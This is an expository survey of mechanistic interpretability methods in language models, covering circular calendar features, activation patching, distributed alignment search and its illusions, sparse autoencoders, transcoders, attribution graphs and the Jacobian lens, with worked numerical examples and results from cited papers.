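In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one direction. They grouped similar directions from sparse autoencoders, then applied PCA to the activations reconstructed from each group. In GPT-2 small, the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century each formed a circle in calendar order. In Mistral 7B, the days and months did too. The circles usually appeared in the second and third components because the first reflected how strongly the feature was present, so a plot of only the first two could miss them.

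Engels and colleagues then gave models 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar ones about months. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the weekday questions and 143 of the month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. To locate the weekday circle, they kept the top five principal components and fitted a probe with two outputs, cos(2πα/7) and sin(2πα/7), where α is the number of the day. If Monday is day 0, the probe should map Monday to (1, 0) and Tuesday to about (0.62, 0.78).

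Such a probe is weak evidence of a circle by itself, because a linear map from six or more dimensions can usually put seven points on a circle in any order. This is one reason to restrict the probe to a few components. The PCA plots are better evidence because PCA doesn't use the order of the days.

Karkada and colleagues later also found the circles in simple word embeddings, which learn only from how often words appear near each other. How often two months appear together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. If it depended only on that distance, the principal components would be sine and cosine waves, and the lowest-frequency pair would trace a circle. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other symmetries and uses it to explain why language models represent celestial objects on a sphere. A month circle can therefore arise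 from the statistics of text even if the model does no calendar arithmetic.

It is less clear whether the space between the days means anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifts Monday's activation towards Sunday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with 22 clock times on each day. The time of day lay mostly along the first principal component, nearly perpendicular to the plane of the weekday circle. Within that plane, clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved the activation about as much as clock times did.

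Gupta and colleagues also looked at nearly 50,000 excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday. At first the activations seemed to fill the space between the days, but much of this spread came from the preceding text, which shifted all seven days together. After correcting for that shift, they found seven separate clusters. They conclude that the model has seven discrete states arranged in a circle. A researcher who draws a smooth curve through the cluster averages is adding structure not found in the activations.

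### Readable but not necessarily used

None of these methods can show that the network uses the subspace they find. The subspace may be like the spare neuron added to the difference network, which was perfectly readable but had no effect on the output. GPT-2 has circles for days and months, yet it answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions correctly. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which language models encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require. In other studies, a probe's accuracy at reading a property was a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour depended on it.

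Even a subspace that the network uses may not play the obvious role. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would in ordinary addition, and then converting 14 to February. It does not rotate halfway around the month circle, although a probe can read that circle at the word "August" throughout the network. The addition happens at the last token, around layer 18, and a probe can't reliably read the circle for the answer there until layers 22 to 25. The circle at "August" may still give later layers the starting month, since Engels and colleagues could change the answers of similar models by altering it.

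## How can an experiment show that the network uses a subspace?

Researchers test whether a network uses a subspace by changing the part of the activation that lies in that subspace while the network is running, and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

### Ablation and activation patching

The simplest change is ablation, which removes the contribution of a neuron, an attention head, a whole layer or a subspace. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares three common replacements for the removed activation: zeros, the average activation over many prompts, and the activation from another prompt (resampling). Zero may be a value that the part never normally takes, and so may the average. For example, the average of the seven weekday activations lies near the centre of the circle they form, where no day's activation lies. Resampling gives a realistic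 value, but it may not fit with the rest of the activation. In each case the remaining parts work on altered inputs, which also complicates the faithfulness scores that researchers use to compare circuits.

A network may normally use a part even if ablating it has no effect, because later attention heads can partly compensate for the loss. Ablation can also make a part seem more important than it is. In an example Hu and colleagues give from neuroscience, suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts a zebra finch's singing at once, but birds that permanently lose the region recover their singing. The sudden silencing also disrupts circuits downstream, so its effect exaggerates what the region itself does.

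Activation patching tests a more specific prediction. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher runs the model on the first prompt (the source) and saves the activation of one part. They then run it on the second prompt (the base), replacing that part's activation with the saved one. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the part probably helps retrieve the landmark's location, since random damage would be unlikely to produce "Paris".

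### Patching only a subspace

A whole activation carries many things at once, so researchers often patch only a subspace of it:

h′ = (I − P)h + Ph_source

Here h is the base activation, I is the identity matrix, and P is the matrix that projects onto the subspace. Ph_source is the part of the source activation inside the subspace, and (I − P)h is the part of the base activation outside it. Leaving out Ph_source ablates the subspace. For a single direction v of length 1, P = vvᵀ and the formula becomes h′ = h + (v·h_source − v·h)v.

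In the earlier example with classes A and B, the second of three numbers gave the class. Patching that direction from (10, 1, 0), an A, into (−10, −1, 0), a B, gives (−10, 1, 0). This changes the class to A and leaves the large first number unchanged.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers need a hypothesis about what the network computes before they can predict the result of a patch. Causal abstraction makes the hypothesis precise by treating the proposed algorithm as a set of variables, each computed from earlier ones. An alignment pairs each variable with part of the network. An interchange intervention gives a variable the value it had for the source input, and gives the matching part of the network its activation for that same input. If the algorithm and the network produce the same output after every such swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. The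 outputs rarely all agree in practice, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that produce matching outputs.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a tiny network that computes "p and q", with 1 for true and 0 for false. Its two neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20°, h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q, and the network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. The algorithm has one variable for p and one for q.

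Let the base input be p = 0, q = 1 and the source input be p = 1, q = 1. If the algorithm takes p from the source, both variables are true, so it outputs "true". If we pair p with the first neuron and copy that neuron's value from the source, the neurons are 0.60 and 0.94. They add up to 1.54, so the network outputs "false". If we instead undo the rotation, copy the first coordinate from the source and rotate back, the neurons are 0.60 and 1.28. They add up to 1.88, so the network outputs "true". The network has separate variables for p and q, but neither variable is a single neuron.

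The unrotated alignment still scores 94%, because patching gives the expected answer for 15 of the 16 possible pairs of base and source. But only four of the 16 swaps of p should change the answer, so a patch that did nothing would score 75%. Accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline.

### Distributed alignment search

Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search (DAS), finds such a rotation by training:

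1. Choose a layer, a variable in the algorithm and a number of dimensions k.
2. Start with any rotation matrix R.
3. Run the network on a base and a source input, and rotate their activations to get Rh and Rh_source.
4. Replace the first k coordinates of Rh with those of Rh_source, rotate back with R⁻¹, and let the network finish its computation.
5. Make the matching swap in the algorithm, and adjust R by gradient descent so that the network's output moves closer to the algorithm's. Leave the network's own weights unchanged.
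6. Repeat for many pairs of inputs, then measure the accuracy on new pairs.

The first k rows of R span the subspace, so step 4 is the patching formula above. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains that the remaining coordinates can hold other variables, or activity that doesn't matter for the task. A later version of DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns the number of dimensions k, so researchers don't have to search for it by hand.

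Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that takes four objects and outputs whether the first two match if and only if the last two do. The obvious algorithm computes the two comparisons and then compares the results. On the training pairs, DAS aligned this algorithm with the network's first layer with up to 100% accuracy, whereas a brute-force search over alignments with groups of neurons reached at most 60%. An alternative algorithm that stores the first object until the final step stayed near chance (50%). DAS also failed to find the first object's identity within the subspace for the first comparison, which suggests that the subspace represents only whether the objects match.

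The second test shows why this last check matters. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. In it they found a subspace that seemed to represent whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". Its accuracy was 100%, but they could split the subspace almost perfectly into one part for each word's identity. So the model was storing the two words and had not necessarily compared them yet.

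### An effect that the patch creates

Patching a subspace can give the expected output even if the network doesn't normally use that subspace. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how. Suppose a layer produces two numbers, (1, 0) for one kind of input and (−1, 0) for the other, and the network outputs the second number. The output is always 0, so the network doesn't use the difference between the inputs.

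| Direction patched from (1, 0) into (−1, 0) | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |

Patching either number alone has no effect. On the diagonal, the two inputs differ by √2, so the patch adds √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1). Patching in the opposite direction gives an output of −1. The patch takes a difference from the first number, which the output ignores, and writes it into the second, which had never varied. The output now follows the kind of input perfectly, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the diagonal carries this information through the network. Makelov and colleagues call the first number's direction "disconnected" and the second's "dormant".

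They expect this to be common in MLP layers. In GPT-2 small, 3,072 neurons write to 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the layer's output. Activity along many of these dimensions can still differ between inputs.

Their main test used sentences that name two people, such as Mary and John, and end with "John gave a bottle of milk to". GPT-2 small continues with the right name, "Mary". Earlier work had found that the model uses a signal about which name came first, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for this signal in that MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. They then measured what percentage of the logit gap between the right and wrong names each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

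| What they patched | Gap removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: the same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: all neurons | −8% | 0% |
| Residual stream: DAS direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: the same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream: whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

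The MLP direction has much less effect without its disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP shifts the output slightly toward the correct name. The residual-stream direction passes both checks. No direction in the residual stream is disconnected from everything later, so for the first check they removed the part that the three most important later heads can't read. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so such an effect isn't evidence that the MLP learned anything relevant.

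Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern for facts in GPT2-XL, a larger model. Patching one direction in an MLP could make the model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, but the effect disappeared when they removed the direction's disconnected part. They also showed that such a patch is nearly equivalent to adding a rank-one matrix to the MLP's output weights, which is how a popular method edits facts. This could explain why the method works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. A successful edit therefore doesn't show where a fact is stored.

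### Is it really an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They think these directions reflect how networks represent things. Inputs naturally cause variation in directions that later layers ignore, so even a genuine representation may have a disconnected part.

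Wu and colleagues use as their example a toy network from the original paper, which turns an input x into three numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third. The third number carries the input. Patching it from x = 5 into x = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5, but after its disconnected part is removed, the same patch gives only 1.8. The test would therefore wrongly classify a genuine direction as an illusion.

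This figure holds only if what remains of the direction is not rescaled to length 1. The patching formula requires that rescaling, and with it the output is 5 again. Rescaling also returns the output to 5 for (1, 1, 0)/√2, the direction that Makelov and colleagues call illusory in this network. Both directions pass the test with rescaling and lose most of their effect without it. Wu and colleagues are right that the test can't settle the matter alone, though their calculation is weaker evidence than it looks.

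They also point out that the MLP patch flipped only about 4% of answers, which they would call a failure to find any structure. In their own experiments, a direction in the residual stream flipped about 70%. A patch can close half the logit gap without changing any answers, for example by moving the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that several parts of a network often share a signal, so three parts with an effect this size could together change the answer.

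The criticism of the experiment on facts is more serious. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. If a direction only has to turn "Paris" into "Rome" for one pair, the experiment tests the trivial algorithm "return the source's answer", and the direction probably wouldn't work for other facts. This objection doesn't apply to their experiment on names, which they tested on new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

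The remaining disagreement is partly about what counts as an explanation. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP could contain two genuine signals that normally cancel out, and that no definition of a true explanation they have would exclude this. They think this possibility is unlikely, because the same argument would apply to almost any MLP between two parts that communicate. The result with random weights makes their view more convincing.

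The two papers suggest safeguards such as training on many varied pairs, testing on different ones, and comparing the result with patching the whole part. Searching in the residual stream is also safer, because everything that earlier layers pass on at that position goes through it, whereas a signal can bypass a patch in an MLP. An untrained network is a useful control. Geiger and colleagues found that DAS could not beat chance on small random networks but could when the hidden layer was far larger than the input.

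### Flexible maps can fit almost any algorithm

DAS uses a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any invertible function can replace the rotation, then under a few conditions any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves that task. The set of possible inputs must be countable, as it is for text. No two inputs may produce the same activation in any layer, and for every output, each layer must have an activation that leads to it. The order of the algorithm's steps must also fit the order of the layers.

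Roughly, the proof works because the function can act as a lookup table. Each input has its own activation, so the function can label that activation with the value of the algorithm's variable and the input's identity. Swapping the variable between two inputs can create a label that no normal input has. The inverse function can send this new label to any activation, including one that makes the network produce the output the algorithm predicts. The match with the algorithm therefore comes from the function, and the network only needs to be able to produce that output.

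The experiments show that gradient descent can find such maps in practice. Sutter and colleagues used the same matching task as Geiger and colleagues. Rotations worked much worse in the third layer than in the first, but a flexible nonlinear map worked almost perfectly in every layer. It also scored over 80% on an untrained network. For the task with two names, they tried to align an algorithm that checks the order of the names with Pythia, a family of open language models. Nonlinear maps reached 100% on untrained models. They could also align the algorithm with trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which can't do the task.

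One model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer nonlinear map scored nearly 100% both before training began and throughout it. The accuracy of rotations rose roughly in line with the model's ability.

The nonlinear maps worked on new sentences when the names had appeared in training, but failed when the names were new. To detect memorisation, the held-out data therefore has to differ from the training data in a way that would make a memorised solution fail.

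Allowing only rotations and a few dimensions makes the test harder to pass by accident. A single direction in GPT-2 small's residual stream has only 767 free parameters, so it can't store a separate answer for each of many thousands of pairs. Keeping k small also matters because swapping all 768 dimensions at the last layer would give the source's answer. But a rotation can miss variables that the network represents nonlinearly, like those in the division model whose answers a linear probe couldn't read. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between a simple map and an accurate one. They also found that even rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so a rotation may learn some of the task too.

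### Linear maps can mislead too

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that linearity is not a sufficient safeguard. A rotation makes a patch read and write along the same direction, but a general invertible linear map can read along one direction, a, and write along another, b, as long as a·b = 1. If a model has one direction that separates the inputs and an unrelated one that controls the output, such a map can often connect them. Sutter and colleagues prove this for linear maps when the inputs are separated clearly enough, and a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

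They first tried a rule that no competent model would follow, in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine one takes a plural verb ("the woman next to the counter are"). In Pythia-1B, a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates was enough to make the subject's gender control the verb after a patch.

The second case is more worrying because the rule is plausible. When Llama-3.1-8B adds 27 and 64, it might store a variable for whether to carry a one. If so, replacing this variable with its value for 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not produce this effect reliably, but the slightly more flexible map could. However, ablating the two-dimensional subspace that the map found only lowered the model's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while ablating random subspaces left it at about 99.1%. Later layers could compensate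 for some of the damage, so this result alone doesn't prove that the model ignores the subspace.

Sutter and colleagues therefore also moved activations to points across the plane and recorded the output at each. For the carry, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the one that changed the answer, and unpatched activations lay in a region where neither change occurred. For a genuine feature (whether a subject is singular or plural), unpatched activations already lay in the regions that produced the matching verbs. Mapping the outputs is a better check than accuracy alone because it shows whether the patch relies on a difference that already affects the model's output.

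Philosophers have long faced a similar problem, which is that almost any object implements almost any computation if any mapping between physical and computational states is allowed. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) argues that researchers should judge mappings by how well they support generalisation and prediction. This criterion fits the failure on new names, but it doesn't specify how much generalisation is enough. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that agreement under interventions alone doesn't determine where in the network each variable is. Nor does it identify a unique algorithm, since several may fit the same network.

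Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers who want to show what a part does, and not only that it matters, first state the operation it performs. They should then predict where and when a change should have effects, and which later quantities should change or stay the same. The evidence for the residual-stream direction for name order in GPT-2 small comes closer to this standard than a patching score alone would. Makelov and colleagues showed that the heads already thought to produce the signal write to this direction. They also calculated which direction would most change where the later name-copying heads attend. Its cosine similarity with the DAS direction was 0.78, far higher than for random directions.

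## What can be done when features outnumber dimensions?

Distributed alignment search looks for one small subspace that carries a variable the researcher has specified in advance. This is of limited use if a layer represents thousands of features and each input activates a different handful. A sparse dictionary suits that case better. It is a list of directions, usually far more than the layer has dimensions, and it describes each activation as a sum of a few of those directions.

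### Sparse autoencoders

The usual way to learn such a list is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one wide hidden layer, to reproduce another network's activations. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) gives the standard form, in which x is an activation and x̂ is its reconstruction:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The columns of W_dec are the dictionary's directions, and each entry of z, called a latent, is the strength of one direction. (Many papers call latents "features", which assumes that the network really represents them.) Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimise

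‖x − x̂‖² + λΣzᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, and a larger λ leaves fewer latents active. The directions need a fixed length, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the latents and lengthening the directions.

Suppose the activations have two numbers and the dictionary has three directions, 120° apart: v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The encoder uses the same three directions, b_pre is (1, 1), every entry of b_enc is −0.2, and λ is 0.4. The activation (3, 1) then goes through these steps:

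| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Subtract b_pre | (2, 0) |
| Multiply by each direction | 2, −1, −1 |
| Add b_enc | 1.8, −1.2, −1.2 |
| Apply ReLU to get the latents | 1.8, 0, 0 |
| Decode: 1.8v₁ + b_pre | (2.8, 1) |
| Loss: 0.2² + 0.4 × 1.8 | 0.76 |

The SAE finds the right direction but underestimates its strength, which is 2. A latent of 2 would reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the penalty would bring the loss to 0.80, which is higher than the loss at the underestimate. Some newer designs avoid this underestimate. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest latents and needs no penalty. A JumpReLU leaves values above a threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero.

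The example also works only because a single direction is active. If v₁ and v₂ both had strength 2, interference would reduce both latents to 0.8. SAEs, like the pentagon model, therefore rely on features rarely being active together.

### Transcoders

An SAE describes the activations at one point in the network but doesn't explain how the network computed them. A transcoder has the same structure but learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so it can replace the layer. Each latent reads from the residual stream with a weighted sum and writes a fixed vector back. To measure how strongly one latent directly affects another in a later layer, you can take the dot product of the vector the first writes and the weights the second uses to read.

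Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents read the residual stream at one layer but can write to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted MLP output, then

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_k≤ℓ W_dec,k→ℓ a_k

The loss is again reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty. The penalty for each latent is proportional to tanh(c‖w‖a), where a is its activation, w is all its output vectors joined into one, and c is a constant. Because tanh levels off, the penalty for a very strong activation is only slightly larger than for a moderately strong one.

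Anthropic trained these transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest for the research model had 10 million latents, with an average of 88 active per token and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million latents, with an average of 235 active per token and an error of about 21.7%.

Letting each latent write to many layers makes explanations shorter. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a chain of seven Copenhagen latents, each activating the next, which the cross-layer version reduced to latents in the first layer. But in the per-layer version, latents for Copenhagen and Denmark also reinforced each other from layer to layer. If the real model does this too, the shorter explanation is wrong about how the model works. This error is possible because a transcoder only imitates the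 layers, whereas parameter decomposition splits up their actual weights.

### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of how the latents active on one prompt combine to produce the model's output. One of Ameisen and colleagues' examples is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". They build the graph as follows:

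1. **Replace the MLPs.** The transcoder's predictions take the place of the MLP outputs. By itself, this replacement model isn't very accurate. Its top prediction matched the original's on only 50% of test prompts, although the test left out easy tokens that the original predicted with high confidence.
2. **Add error terms.** For the chosen prompt, they calculate the difference between each real MLP output and its reconstruction, and add it back as a constant.
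3. **Freeze the attention patterns.** The attention heads keep the attention fractions from the original run, and layer normalisation keeps its original scaling. The model's output on this prompt is now exactly the same as the original's, but the error terms guarantee that, so it is not evidence that the explanation is right.
4. **Calculate the edges.** The only nonlinear step left is each latent's own JumpReLU. The input to a latent is therefore a sum of contributions from earlier latents, token embeddings and error terms. If a latent has activation 3 and its weight to a later one is 0.5, the edge between them is 1.5. The weight adds up every path through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads that doesn't go through another latent.
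5. **Prune.** The full graph can have millions of edges. To rank the nodes, they take the absolute values of the edges, scale each node's incoming edges to sum to one, and put the results in a matrix A. The sum A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I then gives the influence of each node on every other along paths of any length. Removing nodes with little influence on the output typically cuts their number by a factor of ten, while the share of the behaviour explained falls by 20%.
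6. **Label and group the latents.** Researchers look at the text that activates each latent and the tokens it promotes, then group similar ones by hand. Three different latents for "digital" can form one group here, because all that matters is that the word starts with D.
7. **Intervene on the original model.** They change a group's activations and check whether later groups and the output change as the graph predicts.

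In the finished graph, latents for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate latents that promote each word's first letter, and these feed into others that promote "DAG". Reversing the sign of either the "Digital" or the "Analytics" group of latents weakened the "say DA_" group, as predicted.

The last step is essential because the graph describes the replacement model, which may work differently from the original. Across many pairs of latents, the graph's influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of real ablations. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both models, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. Graphs are therefore better evidence for single steps than for long chains of steps.

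Some graphs leave out the computation that matters most. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers B when asked whether the Second World War ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865. The graph traces this answer to the token "B" in the question, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that happens in the computation of attention patterns, which the graph omits. In another example, a request for malware was written in scrambled capital letters, and nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. Error terms have no incoming edges, so the graph doesn't show why the model refused.

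Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) addressed the first problem in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, so they could split it into contributions from pairs of latents, one at each position, and add these contributions to the graphs. Several other groups have re-implemented attribution graphs for open models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, according to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools.

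### Do dictionaries find the network's own features?

A larger dictionary leaves less of the activation unexplained, but its latents also become more specific, which researchers call feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". No latent was active on all twelve, and latents in larger transcoders were active on fewer of them. A related problem is absorption, where a specific latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs. The general latent may then represent something like "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles", a category that the model itself seems unlikely to use.

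A latent with a clear meaning also doesn't prove that the network learned anything. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether marked tokens in a text activated the latent. For the largest model, descriptions from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained model, though the gap was clearer for the smallest.

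A likely reason is that even a random network produces similar activations each time the word "France" appears, so an SAE can find a latent for "France". When Heap and colleagues gave every token a new random embedding each time it appeared, the scores dropped to near chance. They also found that latents in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in random models responded mostly to one or a few, a difference the scores didn't reflect. So SAEs can find more abstract structure in trained networks, but a high average score for the descriptions isn't evidence that they have.

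In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on whether SAEs help with a practical task, detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes to do this, then tested them on different datasets with unfamiliar jailbreaks (tricks for bypassing a model's safety training). An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect. A probe that used a single SAE latent couldn't fit the training data. A probe that used about 20 latents did well on familiar kinds of prompts but distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

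Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. SAE probes sometimes outperformed standard methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of those methods gave no consistent improvement. Smith and colleagues moved away from basic research on SAEs, partly because results like these agreed with their own. They still consider SAEs useful for exploration. In their own project, SAEs had quickly revealed formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, which a probe could have used to tell them apart without detecting harm.

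Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, replied that this is the wrong test. Even a perfect list of the model's features might not make probes generalise better, because the experiment tests whether classifiers work best when they depend on only a few concepts. Another commenter pointed out that the model's concept of harm may differ slightly from the one behind the labels. An SAE that found the model's concept would do worse on the labels, but might better predict what the model does.

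These are reasonable objections to the probes with few latents, but they don't explain why Smith and colleagues also found that a linear probe trained on the SAE's full reconstruction did worse than one trained on the original activations. The reconstruction probe could use every latent, so the SAE must have lost relevant information.

Many SAEs have "dense" latents, active on more than 10% of tokens, that may be real features even though they look like a failure of sparsity. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that they reflect real computations, and its classification includes latents that track a token's position. Smith and colleagues also mention Matryoshka SAEs, which make a fairly small change to the loss and seem to have reduced absorption substantially.

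In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026, researchers tried to improve how they interpret latents. In one example, two latents both seem to mean "green" and are active when Claude is asked for the colour of grass. Suppressing the first makes Claude answer "Red", but suppressing the second has no effect. The second connects to later latents for hexadecimal colour codes, and suppressing it does change Claude's answer to the question "What is the hex value of green?"

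The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.7 guess which of several similar latents would affect an answer. They scored each guess from 0, if it ranked the right latent first, to 1, if it ranked it last. When the model saw only the text that most activates each latent, which is the standard way to interpret one, it averaged 0.457, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Adding the tokens that each latent promotes and its connections to later latents improved the average to 0.355. The test covered only ten groups of latents, but it suggests that the usual labels are a poor guide to what a latent does.

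Anthropic's June 2026 update addresses the large number of active latents by training an SAE on activations averaged over a whole turn of a conversation. A judge model chose the averaged latents as a complete description of the turn 77% of the time. Using them to pick the right turn from ten gave 74% accuracy, compared with 95% for ordinary latents, which often identify particular words.

### The Jacobian lens

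*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) constructs a dictionary of directions without training one. Its Jacobian lens, or J-lens, assigns one direction to each token in the model's vocabulary. It refines the older logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to a middle layer's activation as if it came from the final layer. The logit lens works well near the end of the network but worse in earlier layers, where the same concept may lie along a different direction.

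A Jacobian is a matrix of rates of change. Here, its entry in row i and column j is how much number i in the final residual stream changes per small change in number j at layer ℓ. Gurnee and colleagues calculate

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

where E is an average over positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 prompts. Averaging removes effects specific to one context and leaves what the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. They multiply J_ℓ by the unembedding matrix W_U, and each row of W_U J_ℓ is the J-lens vector for one token.

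For example, suppose the residual stream has two numbers and the final logit for "spider" is the first one, so its unembedding vector is (1, 0). If the first row of J_ℓ is (0.1, 0.9), the J-lens vector for "spider" at layer ℓ is (0.1, 0.9). The second number matters most at that layer, and the logit lens would ignore it. To read a whole activation h, the J-lens computes softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)), where norm is the model's final normalisation, and lists the top tokens.

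They call the set of activations that can be built from a few J-lens vectors the J-space. Despite its name, this isn't a low-rank subspace. There are more tokens than dimensions, and in the middle layers the J-lens vectors together span most of the residual stream. What makes the J-space small is that a point in it must be a sum of at most k vectors, usually 25 or fewer, with no negative coefficients. Two such points can add up to one that needs 50 vectors and so lies outside it, which could not happen in a subspace. The part of a typical activation that lies in the J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variance. (*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, uses "J-space" for the range of layers where the lens works best, which is something else.)

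To test whether models use these directions, Gurnee and colleagues swapped an activation's coordinates along two J-lens vectors and left everything perpendicular to both unchanged. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8. When they swapped the coordinates for "spider" and "ant", it answered 6, although neither word appears in the prompt. On 50 such two-step questions, swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

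They also built concept vectors without the lens, by averaging activations from prompts about each concept, and split each vector into a J-space part and a remainder. In one experiment, the model had to name an item it had been told to think of, and a swap succeeded if the new item was among the model's top five outputs. In the other, the model had to answer a two-step question, and a swap succeeded only if the new answer ranked first.

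| What they swapped | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vectors | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the relevant J-space coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part held only about 6–7% of the concept vectors' variance in the first experiment and 10–15% in the second, so its effect was far larger than its share of the variance would suggest. The first result is partly true by construction, since the lens picks out directions that make the model say particular words. The second is more informative, because "spider" is an intermediate concept rather than the answer. The vector for "spider" might still contain some of the vector for "8", but swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers. The J-lens vectors also weren't trained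 on these questions, so they are less likely than a map trained by distributed alignment search to have learned the task itself.

The same vector can serve several purposes. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the capital, language and continent the model gave. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps worked, or 101 at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the lens before the swap, especially numbers.

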